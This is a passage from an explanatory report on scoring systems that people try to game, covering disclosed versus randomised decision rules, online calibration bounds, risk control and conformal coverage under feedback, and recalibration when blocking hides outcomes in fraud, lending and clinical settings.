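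Disclosing part of the rule can work better than disclosing all of it or none. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of applicants are qualified and the rest can imitate them. Imitation lowers an applicant's utility by 0.75, and acceptance raises it by 1. If applicants know the rule, all the unqualified ones imitate, and accuracy is 67%. If the scorer instead names two possible rules and applicants think each equally likely, imitation offers at most a 50% chance of acceptance, so no one imitates and accuracy is 100%. Some disclosure can still help qualified people prepare. A software company might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, so that good programmers can study them, without revealing enough for weak ones to pass.

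In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the scorer choose the true rule together with the decoys listed alongside it. They assume people are very cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every listed rule. On simulated data, a classifier trained without regard to gaming was 62.9% accurate after people responded, and one trained to expect gaming was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two listed rules and 99.2% with three.

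More ambiguity doesn't always improve accuracy. On American employment data with simulated gaming, accuracy levelled off before the scorer had used all the ambiguity it was allowed. Adding ambiguity to a classifier already trained for full disclosure lowered accuracy towards 50%, the same as guessing. This is probably because such a classifier sets a high threshold that qualified people are expected to meet by adapting, and ambiguity discourages them from doing so. Keeping only the acceptance threshold vague has a limited effect because it acts like making gaming harder.

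The cautious people in this model are a poor match for a fraud ring, which can tolerate many failures. In a 2026 revision of their paper on randomised classifiers, Geary and Gouk simulated people who report their results to one another, with 5% of the reports wrong. On card-fraud data, a hidden fixed rule at first did at least as well as a disclosed random one. Within about 100 reports, people had largely worked out the hidden rule, and it had become less accurate than the random one. Someone testing stolen cards could make 100 attempts very quickly.

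### Choosing the rule at random

Under a randomised rule, the scorer announces several classifiers and the odds of using each, then uses those odds to pick one for each decision. People can know everything except which classifier they will face. The best randomised rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because the scorer can set the odds of using that fixed classifier to 100%.

Suppose that acceptance is worth 2 and that passing either of two classifiers takes effort equivalent to 1.5. People will game a single known classifier, since 2 is more than 1.5. If the scorer picks one of the two by coin toss, gaming one of them gains only 1 on average, so people who can't easily satisfy both will give up. Others will game one classifier and succeed half the time, or stop trying because one of the two already accepts them. Each of these effects reduces gaming, but accuracy improves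 only if the people deterred are mostly unqualified.

Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on real data with simulated gaming. Depending on how hard gaming was, the mixture raised accuracy over the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices. It had no advantage when gaming was very hard or very easy, and it did slightly worse at one difficulty level on the credit data. Using more than two trees added little.

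Randomising doesn't help when the reward rises smoothly with the score. Ball proves that a random linear score can't beat the best fixed one. In Frankel and Kartik's model, for example, people respond to the average β, so varying β around that average doesn't change how much they game the score and only adds noise to the decisions. A lender that sets credit limits by score therefore has much less reason to randomise than one that only accepts or rejects.

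*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a scorer that is still learning. If the scorer keeps each draw secret until people have acted, its excess mistakes over the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of people, so it may never catch up. Revealing the draw beforehand makes much slower growth possible. This doesn't contradict Geary and Gouk, who let the scorer choose its mixture using data from the population it will face, whereas Hutton and colleagues assume an opponent who picks each person to cause as many mistakes as possible.

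Even when the random draws are revealed, randomising has a lasting advantage only in some settings. Let T be the number of people, d the complexity of the set of possible rules, and Δ the largest number of other profiles that anyone can adopt. If some rule in the set makes no mistakes, a randomised method can keep the expected number of mistakes to roughly √(T·d·ln Δ). When T is small, this is a better guarantee than fixed methods offer. Once T exceeds dΔ², no method can guarantee fewer than about dΔ mistakes, and randomising no longer improves on that limit. With d = 10 and Δ = 20, this happens after 4,000 people, a number that a large payment company would reach within minutes.

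The method also has the practical drawback of accepting everyone in some randomly chosen rounds. It does this because people who are sure of acceptance have no reason to disguise their features. A bank that did this would learn its applicants' true features, but would have to make some loans it expected to lose money on.

Randomising can also be hard to defend, because two people with identical records may get different decisions. Geary and Gouk reply that a strict fixed rule is unfair too, since it turns away qualified people who lack the means to game it. They add that the scorer may need audited or publicly verifiable draws, because people who suspect it always uses the same classifier will game that one.

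## What can be guaranteed against agents who keep adapting?

A scorer can keep its probabilities calibrated on average no matter how people adapt, provided it randomises a little and learns every outcome promptly. The proof doesn't depend on why outcomes change, so it covers gaming as well as recessions. But the resulting scores can be almost useless for decisions, and few scorers learn every outcome promptly. Other methods guarantee a limit on an error rate rather than calibrated probabilities, but only if people's reactions are limited.

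### Forecasting against an opponent

The theory of online calibration treats forecasting as a game of T rounds. In each round the forecaster announces a probability of harm while an opponent decides whether harm occurs. Both know everything that happened in earlier rounds. If n(p) rounds have the forecast p and harm occurs in m(p) of them, the total calibration error is

$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} |\,m(p) - p\,n(p)\,|$$

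Dividing by T gives the ECE with a separate band for every forecast value.

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent can work out each forecast in advance and cause harm exactly when it is below 50%. The forecasts are then off by at least 50 percentage points on average. The bank that reviewed every account scoring 50% or more faced the same problem.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration by randomising, even if the opponent knows the method and the whole history but not the current random draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper without review on the ground that the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

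An example in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) shows why randomising helps. Suppose that forecasts of 30% have so far been too high and forecasts of 40% too low, each by at least one whole case in total. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them. If no harm occurs, a forecast of 30% adds 0.3 to the total error, while a forecast of 40% removes 0.4. If harm occurs, a forecast of 30% removes 0.7, while a forecast of 40% adds 0.6. Either way, the error falls by 0.05 on average, even if the forecaster doesn't know how risky the current item is.

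Hart's proof shows that, over a million rounds, a forecaster can keep the expected error to 1 percentage point against any opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could calculate the probability of harm in each round and report the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Over T rounds, this rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the average error, and chance would add at most ½√(N/T). With 100 values and a million rounds, each part is at most half a percentage point. The minimax theorem, a basic result about finite two-player games, then implies that some randomised method does equally well against every opponent.

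### How quickly the error can shrink

In Hart's argument, the total error grows as T^(2/3). Nobody improved on that rate for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit value for the lower exponent, 0.662942288.

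The exponent also has a lower limit. Qiao and Valiant showed that an opponent can force the total error to grow at least as fast as T^0.528, and Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389. The higher limit holds even if the opponent ignores the forecasts, so people's reactions aren't the only obstacle to a lower exponent.

This measure of error treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated. Smooth calibration lets errors at nearby forecasts cancel. It is the largest value of

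$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

over all weightings f that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the forecast does. Here y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Researchers already knew how to keep this error to the order of √T, but they could prove only that it must sometimes reach the order of T^(1/3). In November 2026, Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed the gap by proving that no forecaster can beat √T. They developed some of the proof's ideas with the language model GPT-6 Astra.

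The opponent in the proof tracks the running gap between actual and predicted harm. It makes harm more likely when harm has exceeded the predictions so far, and less likely when harm has fallen short. To close the gap, the forecaster has to predict above the raised risk or below the lowered one, which tends to leave high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. If the gap reaches √T/3, the opponent repeats the same outcome in every remaining round, so the gap can't shrink.

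The table shows what the rates imply for a million outcomes, ignoring constants.

| Measure | Rate | Total error | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, best known guarantee | T^0.6629 | 9,500 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary calibration, proven limit | T^0.5439 | 1,830 | 0.18 |
| Smooth calibration, guarantee and limit | T^0.5 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

With a million outcomes, the constants can easily matter more than the exponents. Ji and Gu prove a limit of 9√T/155 for smooth calibration, which is 58, whereas √T alone would be 1,000. The improvement on T^(2/3) also has little practical use so far, since it lowers the average error only from 1 point to 0.95. Dai and Fishelson prove that their forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to run it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an algorithm with an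 exponent below 2/3, but its running time grows roughly as T^3.5, so it would need at least 10²¹ steps. Older methods that achieve T^(2/3) are much faster.

Smooth calibration also doesn't require randomness, so it can be guaranteed even if the opponent sees each forecast before acting. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, illustrate this with the opponent who causes harm whenever the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the errors cancel as they did when the bank split its accounts between 50% and 49.9%. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple non-random method that works against any sequence of outcomes. With a million outcomes, changing the method's forecasts by an average of 0.2 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated.

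A smoothly calibrated scorer can still make the wrong decision every time if it acts on a cut-off. In the alternating example, blocking everything scored above 50% blocks all the harmless items and lets all the harmful ones through. Smooth calibration is therefore better suited to decisions that change gradually with the score, such as credit limits.

### Why calibration isn't enough

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an alternating sequence to show how little calibration can mean. Suppose every odd-numbered payment is fraudulent and every even-numbered one is honest. The table compares three forecasters over a long run. As in the coin example, it splits the Brier score into a calibration part and the variance of outcomes among payments with the same forecast.

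| Forecast, odd payments | Forecast, even payments | Calibration part | Variance part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated and can't tell a fraudulent payment from an honest one. The third is miscalibrated but separates them completely.

A forecaster can improve its calibration by giving forecasts it knows are wrong, which Qiao and Valiant call a cover-up. Suppose 300 payments have a score of 50% and only 140 are fraudulent. If the scorer then gives 50% to 20 payments it knows are fraudulent, the 50% band has 160 frauds among 320 payments and looks perfectly calibrated.

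Foster and Hart's remedy keeps the existing model's bands and changes only the numbers attached to them. Each time the model gives a score, the scorer replaces it with the rate of harm so far among items with that score. The third forecaster's 75% would become 100% the second time it came up. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least its calibration part, whatever the outcomes. The procedure is simple and doesn't randomise, so a fraud team could easily add it to the model it already has.

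This procedure can't recover information that gaming has destroyed. In the two-band example, gaming 100 harmful items raises the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.208. Replacing both scores with the new rates of harm lowers it only to 0.201, so about six-sevenths of the increase remains.

Calibration gives some protection to people who act on the scores. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration is equivalent to no regret, whatever the loss from each mistake, as long as losses are bounded. No regret means that, in hindsight, no other way of turning scores into actions would have done noticeably better. The forecaster who always says 50% passes this test too, because the comparison is only with other rules based on the same scores.

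The protection can also be too weak for rare harms. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a wrongly blocked customer, a one-point error in the probability changes the difference in expected cost between blocking and allowing a payment by 1.05, so an average calibration error of one point could cost up to 1.05 per payment. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, letting every payment through costs only 0.10 per payment on average.

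### What the theorem needs

Above all, the forecaster must see every outcome before making the next forecast. But a cardholder may take weeks to report a fraud, and the scorer may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

Late outcomes are easier to handle than missing ones. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a simple solution for a related forecasting task. If outcomes arrive up to n rounds late, the forecaster runs n copies of its method in turn, so each copy learns its last outcome before it has to forecast again. But each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. If this solution is applied to Hart's guarantee, with a delay of 1,000 payments in a stream of a million, each copy gets 1,000 outcomes and the guaranteed bound on error rises from 1 percentage point to 10. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*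 (2026) describes a single method that updates whenever outcomes arrive and guarantees calibration across many groups at once. Neither approach helps with outcomes that never arrive.

The theorem for ordinary calibration also requires that people can't know the score when they determine the outcome. A fraudster who has copied a fixed model, or tested it thoroughly, can predict its scores before deciding what to submit. The scorer therefore has to make its random draw after the payment arrives and keep the draw unpredictable. The randomness can be tiny. Foster and Hart mention a 1999 method that randomises only between very close forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%.

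Finally, the guarantee covers only the total error over all rounds, which could fall mostly on one week or, as with Perdomo's randomised predictor, on one small group. A total error of 10,000 in a million payments would allow 10,000 frauds with a score of zero.

### Limiting the error rate instead

Some scorers care less about the probabilities than about how much harm gets through. Performative Risk Control, a method by Li and colleagues, aims to keep that harm below a chosen limit while people react to the threshold. It starts with a threshold strict enough to let no harm through, then loosens it in steps.

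Take a lender that automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to human review. The error rate is the share of all applicants whom the lender accepts automatically and who later fall seriously behind on payments. At λ = 1 the lender accepts practically nobody. To move from the current threshold to a looser one, the lender must satisfy

$$\hat R(\lambda) + c + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{current}} - \lambda) \le \alpha$$

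The first term is the error rate the looser threshold would have had on the latest applicants. The second allows for sampling error, and the third allows for how applicants may react to the change. α is the limit.

Suppose the limit is 30%, the sampling allowance is 3 percentage points and τ is 1.4. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.85 requires a reaction allowance of 21 points. That leaves 6 points, so the lender can make the change only if at most 6% of the latest applicants would have been accepted at 0.85 and then fallen behind. The lender then collects new data at 0.85. Those data already reflect people's reaction to the first step, so the next reaction allowance covers only the next step. A single jump from 1 to 0.6 would have required a reaction allowance of 56 points, which exceeds the limit even without any actual errors.

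The lender repeats this until the next step would be too small to be worth taking. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity of the error rate to the threshold, then with a chosen probability every threshold used keeps the error rate within the limit. The error rate at the final threshold is also within a chosen margin of the limit, so the method can't succeed by accepting hardly anyone.

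Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with a simulated reaction, in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by 30 percentage points if that would get them accepted. The limit was 30%, the margin was 8.2 points, and the lender saw 2,000 applicants per round. They found that the sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the method kept within the limit, as guaranteed, when τ was large enough. It also did so at some lower values, including 0.5, so the reaction allowance was probably more cautious than this population required.

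However, the limit was lenient. The researchers had balanced the data so that half the applicants would fall behind, and accepting everyone would have given a 50% error rate. A 30% limit therefore let the lender accept up to 60% of those who would fall behind.

A second experiment used a more realistic delinquency rate of 6.4% and gave each delinquency a random cost between 0 and 1. The aim was to keep the average cost among the worst 10% of cases below 0.25. The method met this target with 10,000 applicants per round, but accepting everyone would have produced an average of only about 0.32.

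The method needs outcomes for people the lender doesn't accept at the current threshold, because it has to estimate what would happen if the lender accepted them. The simulation included these outcomes, but a real lender would have them only if it still lent to many of the people it sent for review.

The method also treats the population's reaction as a fixed function of the threshold. If fraudsters discover a new trick while the threshold stays the same, the error rate can exceed the limit, because the method allows only for reactions to changes in the threshold. It doesn't correct the scores either. If an applicant lowers their predicted risk from 40% to 10% without becoming less risky, their score is still 10%, so the lender can't use it to set an interest rate.

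### Coverage once the population has settled

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen frequency, called coverage. For a payment, the set might be "fraudulent", "honest" or both. To get 90% coverage, the scorer takes a fresh sample with known outcomes, measures how poorly the model fits each one, and sets a cut-off that keeps at least 90% of the true outcomes inside their sets. The guarantee holds for later items only if they come from the same population as the sample.

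Mahrous and Di Pietro aim for coverage on the data that a performatively stable model would produce, since a scorer that keeps retraining may reach such a model. Their result depends on L, a version of the sensitivity described earlier. If two models are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most Ld between the populations they produce.

A simple case shows why L matters. Suppose the probability of harm is a + Lθ, where θ is the forecast. The forecast that matches the harm it produces is

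$$\theta^* = \frac{a}{1-L}$$

If L is 0.9, the stable forecast is 50% when a is 5% and 60% when a is 6%. A one-percentage-point error in a therefore becomes a ten-point error in the stable forecast. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a tenfold increase in error takes a hundred times as much data.

In general, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9. Retraining achieves this rate only for sufficiently well-behaved loss functions. For a more general method, Mahrous and Di Pietro guarantee only a rate of 1/(1 − L)³, which means 1,000 times as much data at L = 0.9.

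In practice, the data requirement can grow less than the formula's multiples of 4 at L = 0.5 and 11 at L = 0.7. In simulations where the gowas to keep coverage within 2 points of its target, the fitted line implies about 200 outcomes at L = 0, 525 at 0.5 and 1,290 at 0.7. The last two are only 2.6 and 6.3 times the first, because part of the requirement didn't depend on L.

The researchers also simulated gaming on real credit records. As the gaming grew stronger, sets based on data from before it began fell well short of 90% coverage. Retraining and then collecting a fresh sample kept coverage close to 90%, but the model's predictions became much less precise.

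If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful coverage in every environment. To prove this, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct two populations that are almost impossible to tell apart. In one, the rate of harm is always slightly above the forecast, say by 0.01 percentage points, until it reaches 99.99%. In the other, it is always below the forecast by the same amount, until it reaches 0.01%. A few thousand outcomes can't reliably distinguish them, yet retraining eventually leads to near-certain harm in the first and almost none in the second. The only set that guarantees coverage in both is "harmful or harmless", which is uninformative. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller gap would again be undetectable.

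This is a worst-case result, so a method may still work well in a particular population with a high L. It concerns coverage at the stable model and doesn't rule out calibration. In both of those populations, a forecast of 50% would be within 0.01 points of the actual rate of harm. Whatever the value of L, a scorer that stopped retraining could also get ordinary coverage from a fresh sample taken under its current model once people had finished reacting.

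A coverage guarantee is weak when harms are rare. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, labeling every payment honest gives 99.9% coverage and catches no fraud.

Scorers rarely know L. Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate it for a lender whose loans change the borrower's chance of default. In this case, L is the size of that change multiplied by the density of applicants near the acceptance threshold. If a loan raises the chance of default by 10 percentage points, and each one-point range of scores contains at most 3% of applicants, L is 0.3 and the lender needs about twice as much data. If the increase is 25 points and the maximum is 4% of applicants, L is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

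The lender can count the applicants near its threshold, but to measure the effect of a loan it needs comparable people who didn't get one. L also rises as gaming gets easier, so an estimate of L from last year's data may be too low by the time the scorer uses it.

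## How can a score be recalibrated when its own decisions hide the outcomes?

Recalibration needs items with known outcomes, but when a system blocks a payment, its operators never find out whether it was fraudulent. Most of the known outcomes come from payments with low scores. A calibration curve fitted to those outcomes can be badly wrong at high scores, and gaming makes the error worse. The most reliable remedy is to let a few high-scoring items through at random, which allows some harm.

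### Where the labels go missing

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a scorer's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) retells, is bail. If a court detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Medicine has long had a related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests when only selected patients receive a definitive test.

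Tax and colleagues point out that a blocked payment remains only suspected fraud. A platform can still read a post it has removed, but it can't see how other users would have reacted.

Other labels arrive late. An investigator's verdict takes minutes to days, and a fraud report from outside the company takes days to weeks. Chargebacks, in which a card issuer reverses a disputed payment, can take months. Appeals against removed posts are also slow, and not everyone whose post is removed appeals.

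Human reviewers fill in some of the missing outcomes, but they look mainly at risky items. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an online merchant whose fraud scores run from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and rejects the 3.2% that score 617 or more. Analysts mostly review the payments in between, so the merchant learns little from their verdicts about the rest.

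### What a scorer learns from approved payments

Suppose a fraud model gives every payment one of four scores, and the scorer blocks payments scored above the 4.8% threshold. The model's low scores are accurate, but its high scores overstate the risk. The scorer recalibrates the model with Platt scaling, using only the payments it approved.

| Score | Payments | Frauds | True rate | Recalibrated score |
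|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 4% |
| 20% (blocked) | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 20% |
| 60% (blocked) | 500 | 200 | 40% | 60% |

The fraud rates among approved payments match their scores exactly, so recalibration changes nothing and the errors in the blocked bands remain. Suppose the people behind 100 of the frauds in the top band now learn how to get a score of 4%.

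| Score | Payments | Frauds | True rate | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 10,100 | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% (blocked) | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 29% |
| 60% (blocked) | 400 | 100 | 25% | 77% |

The extra fraud just below the threshold makes the curve look steeper there, and Platt scaling extends that steeper curve to higher scores. In the top band, gaming has lowered the true fraud rate and raised the recalibrated score, so the error grows from 20 points to 52.

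The 4% band now has a risk of 5.0%, so the scorer will start blocking it too. Blocking it stops 9,600 honest payments and removes the labels used to detect the gaming. Fraudsters can then aim for the 1% band.

Isotonic regression can fail in the opposite direction. Software often extends the last step of the fit to any higher score, so before the gaming, every blocked payment would have had a recalibrated score of 4%. The scorer would then have approved them all, including 500 frauds.

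If approval depends only on the score, the calibration curve is correct wherever labels exist. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases with a perfectly calibrated model. When cases that were hard to predict were more likely to have labels, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 but the calibration curve stayed on the diagonal. The AUROC stayed at 0.84 when harmless cases were twice as likely as harmful ones to have labels, but the model appeared to overstate risk. In that case, 33% of labeled cases with a score of 50% would be harmful.

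Good reviewers can cause this second kind of error. Suppose analysts review a band with a true risk of 10%, stop half the frauds and approve every honest payment. Only 5.3% of the payments they approve are then fraudulent. A scorer that fits its curve to approved payments would roughly halve the band's score, and might then let similar payments skip the review that had made the band look safe. The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes more generally that a model trained on such data estimates risk only among people whom a human has already selected.

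### When acting on the score prevents the harm

Some actions change the outcome instead of hiding it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this problem separately from selective labels. If a bank phones a customer about a suspicious payment and the fraudster gives up, the bank records no fraud. The next model fitted to those records will underestimate the risk of similar payments when no one calls.

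Clinical researchers have studied this problem most closely. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that the better a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take high-risk patients off the drug, so fewer of them end up in hospital. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

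Refitting a score until it is stable doesn't reveal the risk that treatment hides. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, it might settle at 30%. That score would match the patient's risk under that treatment, but doctors following it would treat the patient less than the untreated risk of 50% calls for.

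van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has had no effect on outcomes.

In a hypothetical example, a model correctly predicts untreated risks of 10% and 30% for two equally large groups of patients. Doctors then begin treating everyone who scores above 20%, and the treatment halves their risk. The higher-risk group still scores 30%, but only 15% of its patients now have the event. The AUROC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that watched only these measures might withdraw a model that had prevented half the events in its high-risk group. If the event rate had stayed at 30%, it would have meant that doctors hadn't changed the treatment or that the treatment didn't work.

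The proof follows the same reasoning. Each group has its own score, so if the scores are calibrated in both periods, the group's rate of harm didn't change. Any change in treatment therefore had no effect on that group's average outcome.

The theorem covers only two groups and assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. With more features, patients who share a score could respond to treatment in opposite ways, leaving their average outcome unchanged. Strategic agents can also reduce their risk and move to a lower-scoring group. As in the earlier improvement example, this lowers the base rate while the scores stay calibrated. A harm score that stays calibrated may therefore have been very beneficial.

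Better discrimination doesn't prove that a model benefits patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will live longer. If radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, the policy shortens the survival of patients who have them and raises the model's AUROC. The researchers recommend randomly assigning caregivers to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

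### Letting a random share through

A scorer can learn what happens above its threshold by approving a random share of the payments it would normally block. If payment i has a probability π of getting through, and y is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of frauds is

$$\hat F = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{approved}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat F) = \sum_{\text{all } i} y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

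The variance formula assumes a separate random draw for each payment.

In the payments example after gaming, with only the top two bands blocked, the approved bands contain 1,300 frauds. If the scorer lets 5% of the blocked payments through, it should see about 20 more frauds, each of which represents 20 frauds among the blocked payments. The estimated total is then 1,300 + 20 × 20 = 1,700, which matches the true total. The variance of the estimate is 400 × 0.95/0.05 = 7,600, so the standard error is 87.

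The same weights correct the calibration curve. About 5 of the 20 payments let through from the top band would be fraudulent, a rate of 25% with a standard error of about 10 points. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to rule out the recalibrated score of 77%.

The table uses the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a wrongly blocked customer. The net cost subtracts the savings from no longer blocking some honest customers.

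| Share let through | Extra frauds | Net cost | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 300 | 199 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,500 | 87 |
| 20% | 80 | 6,000 | 40 |

The scorer can reduce the cost by letting small payments through more often than large ones. Tax and colleagues suggest exploring where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. But if a fraudulent payment had only a 0.1% chance of getting through, it is weighted as 1,000 frauds and can dominate the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased, and how best to balance steadiness against bias is still an open question.

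Fraudsters can exploit the share of payments approved at random too. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of approval, someone who keeps retrying a blocked payment will need 20 attempts on average to succeed. The scorer should therefore make one random draw per card or account and apply the result to later attempts.

Corbin and colleagues tested the approach on records from Stanford's hospitals. Their models flagged blood tests with predictable results so that doctors could skip them. When doctors did, the easiest cases had no labels. In a simulated deployment, the AUROC calculated from the remaining labels was up to 20% too low. Randomly withholding some alerts and weighting those cases recovered the true value, though the estimates became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. Random withholding also avoids the need to model why doctors follow some alerts and ignore others.

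Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group for whom nobody calculates or acts on the score. The next model learns from this group alone. If N is the total number of people, n the size of the holdout set, k₁ the average cost without a score and k₂(n) the average cost with a score trained on n people, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

A larger holdout set produces a better score but leaves more people without one. If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the best size is

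$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1-c}}$$

so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best size was 10,271. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases differed by only 8 out of more than 8,000, so the exact size matters little. They didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with more training.

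Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors chose whom to treat. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that withholding a useful score seems ethically doubtful. They argue that the alternative is a less accurate score for everyone, but they make an exception for cases where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

A holdout set removes the effect of the scorer's actions but not the effect of gaming. People in it don't know they are exempt, so they adapt to the score like everyone else. This helps recalibration because the scorer needs to know the risk associated with the features people now present.

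### Auditing every band

When a reviewer can judge harm from the item itself, the operator can get a label without letting the item through. A platform can audit removed posts, and a chatbot company can generate a reply to a blocked request, withhold it from the user and have someone label it. This takes reviewers' time, and some of their labels will be wrong.

The audit has to include low-scoring items, because people who game the system successfully get low scores for harmful items. Labelling 400 random items in each band gives a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. This is enough to find large errors in the upper bands, but if 1 in 1,000 items in the lowest band is harmful, an audit of that size will find none about two-thirds of the time. This is why Facebook's method for estimating how much violating content remains needed tens of thousands of labels.

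Audits work less well for payment fraud. In *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, Tocker (2022) calls manual fraud review extremely noisy, and Tax and colleagues warn that investigators miss well-hidden fraud. A disguise that lowers the score may also fool the reviewer, and the audit would then confirm the score's error.

### Correcting for late labels

A scorer that counts recent payments as legitimate until someone reports fraud will underestimate their risk. If the usual reporting delays are known, it can divide the number of reports so far by the share of frauds usually reported by the payments' current age. Suppose 10,000 payments are 30 days old, 160 have been reported as fraud, and 40% of frauds are usually reported within 30 days. The estimate is 160/0.4 = 400 frauds, or 4% of payments, instead of 1.6%.

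Survival models extend this idea by estimating the delay for each kind of payment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses related weights to estimate calibration curves for patients with incomplete follow-up.

These corrections assume that the delay hasn't changed. If fraudsters switch to small charges that cardholders overlook, perhaps only 20% of frauds will be reported within 30 days. The same 400 frauds would then produce 80 reports and an estimate of 2%. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, so a scorer could wait until it passes, but the curve would then describe payments that are months old. Tax and colleagues note that before labels arrive, a scorer can detect a change in the risk attached to given features only if the features change too.

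Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner than the reports but cover a different selection of payments. Tax and colleagues describe a system that keeps the two kinds of label separate by training one model on the verdicts and another on the reports.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders can estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid without deliberately making bad loans, an approach called reject inference. The simplest version extends the curve fitted to approved applicants to cover rejected ones, as Platt scaling did in the example above. More elaborate versions match rejected applicants with similar approved ones, or give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones.

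The savings depend on two assumptions. Applicants with the same recorded features must be equally risky whether or not the lender approved them, which is not the case if a loan officer uses unrecorded information. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of approval, which a fixed cut-off prevents. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under these assumptions, but only ranges for some measures when the decision-maker knew more than was recorded.

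Such ranges can be wide. In the example after gaming, the scorer knows of 1,300 frauds and has blocked 2,400 payments, any number of which could be fraudulent. Without further assumptions, the overall fraud rate lies between 1.4% and 4.0%. In the blocked bands, where the scorer needs the curve, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

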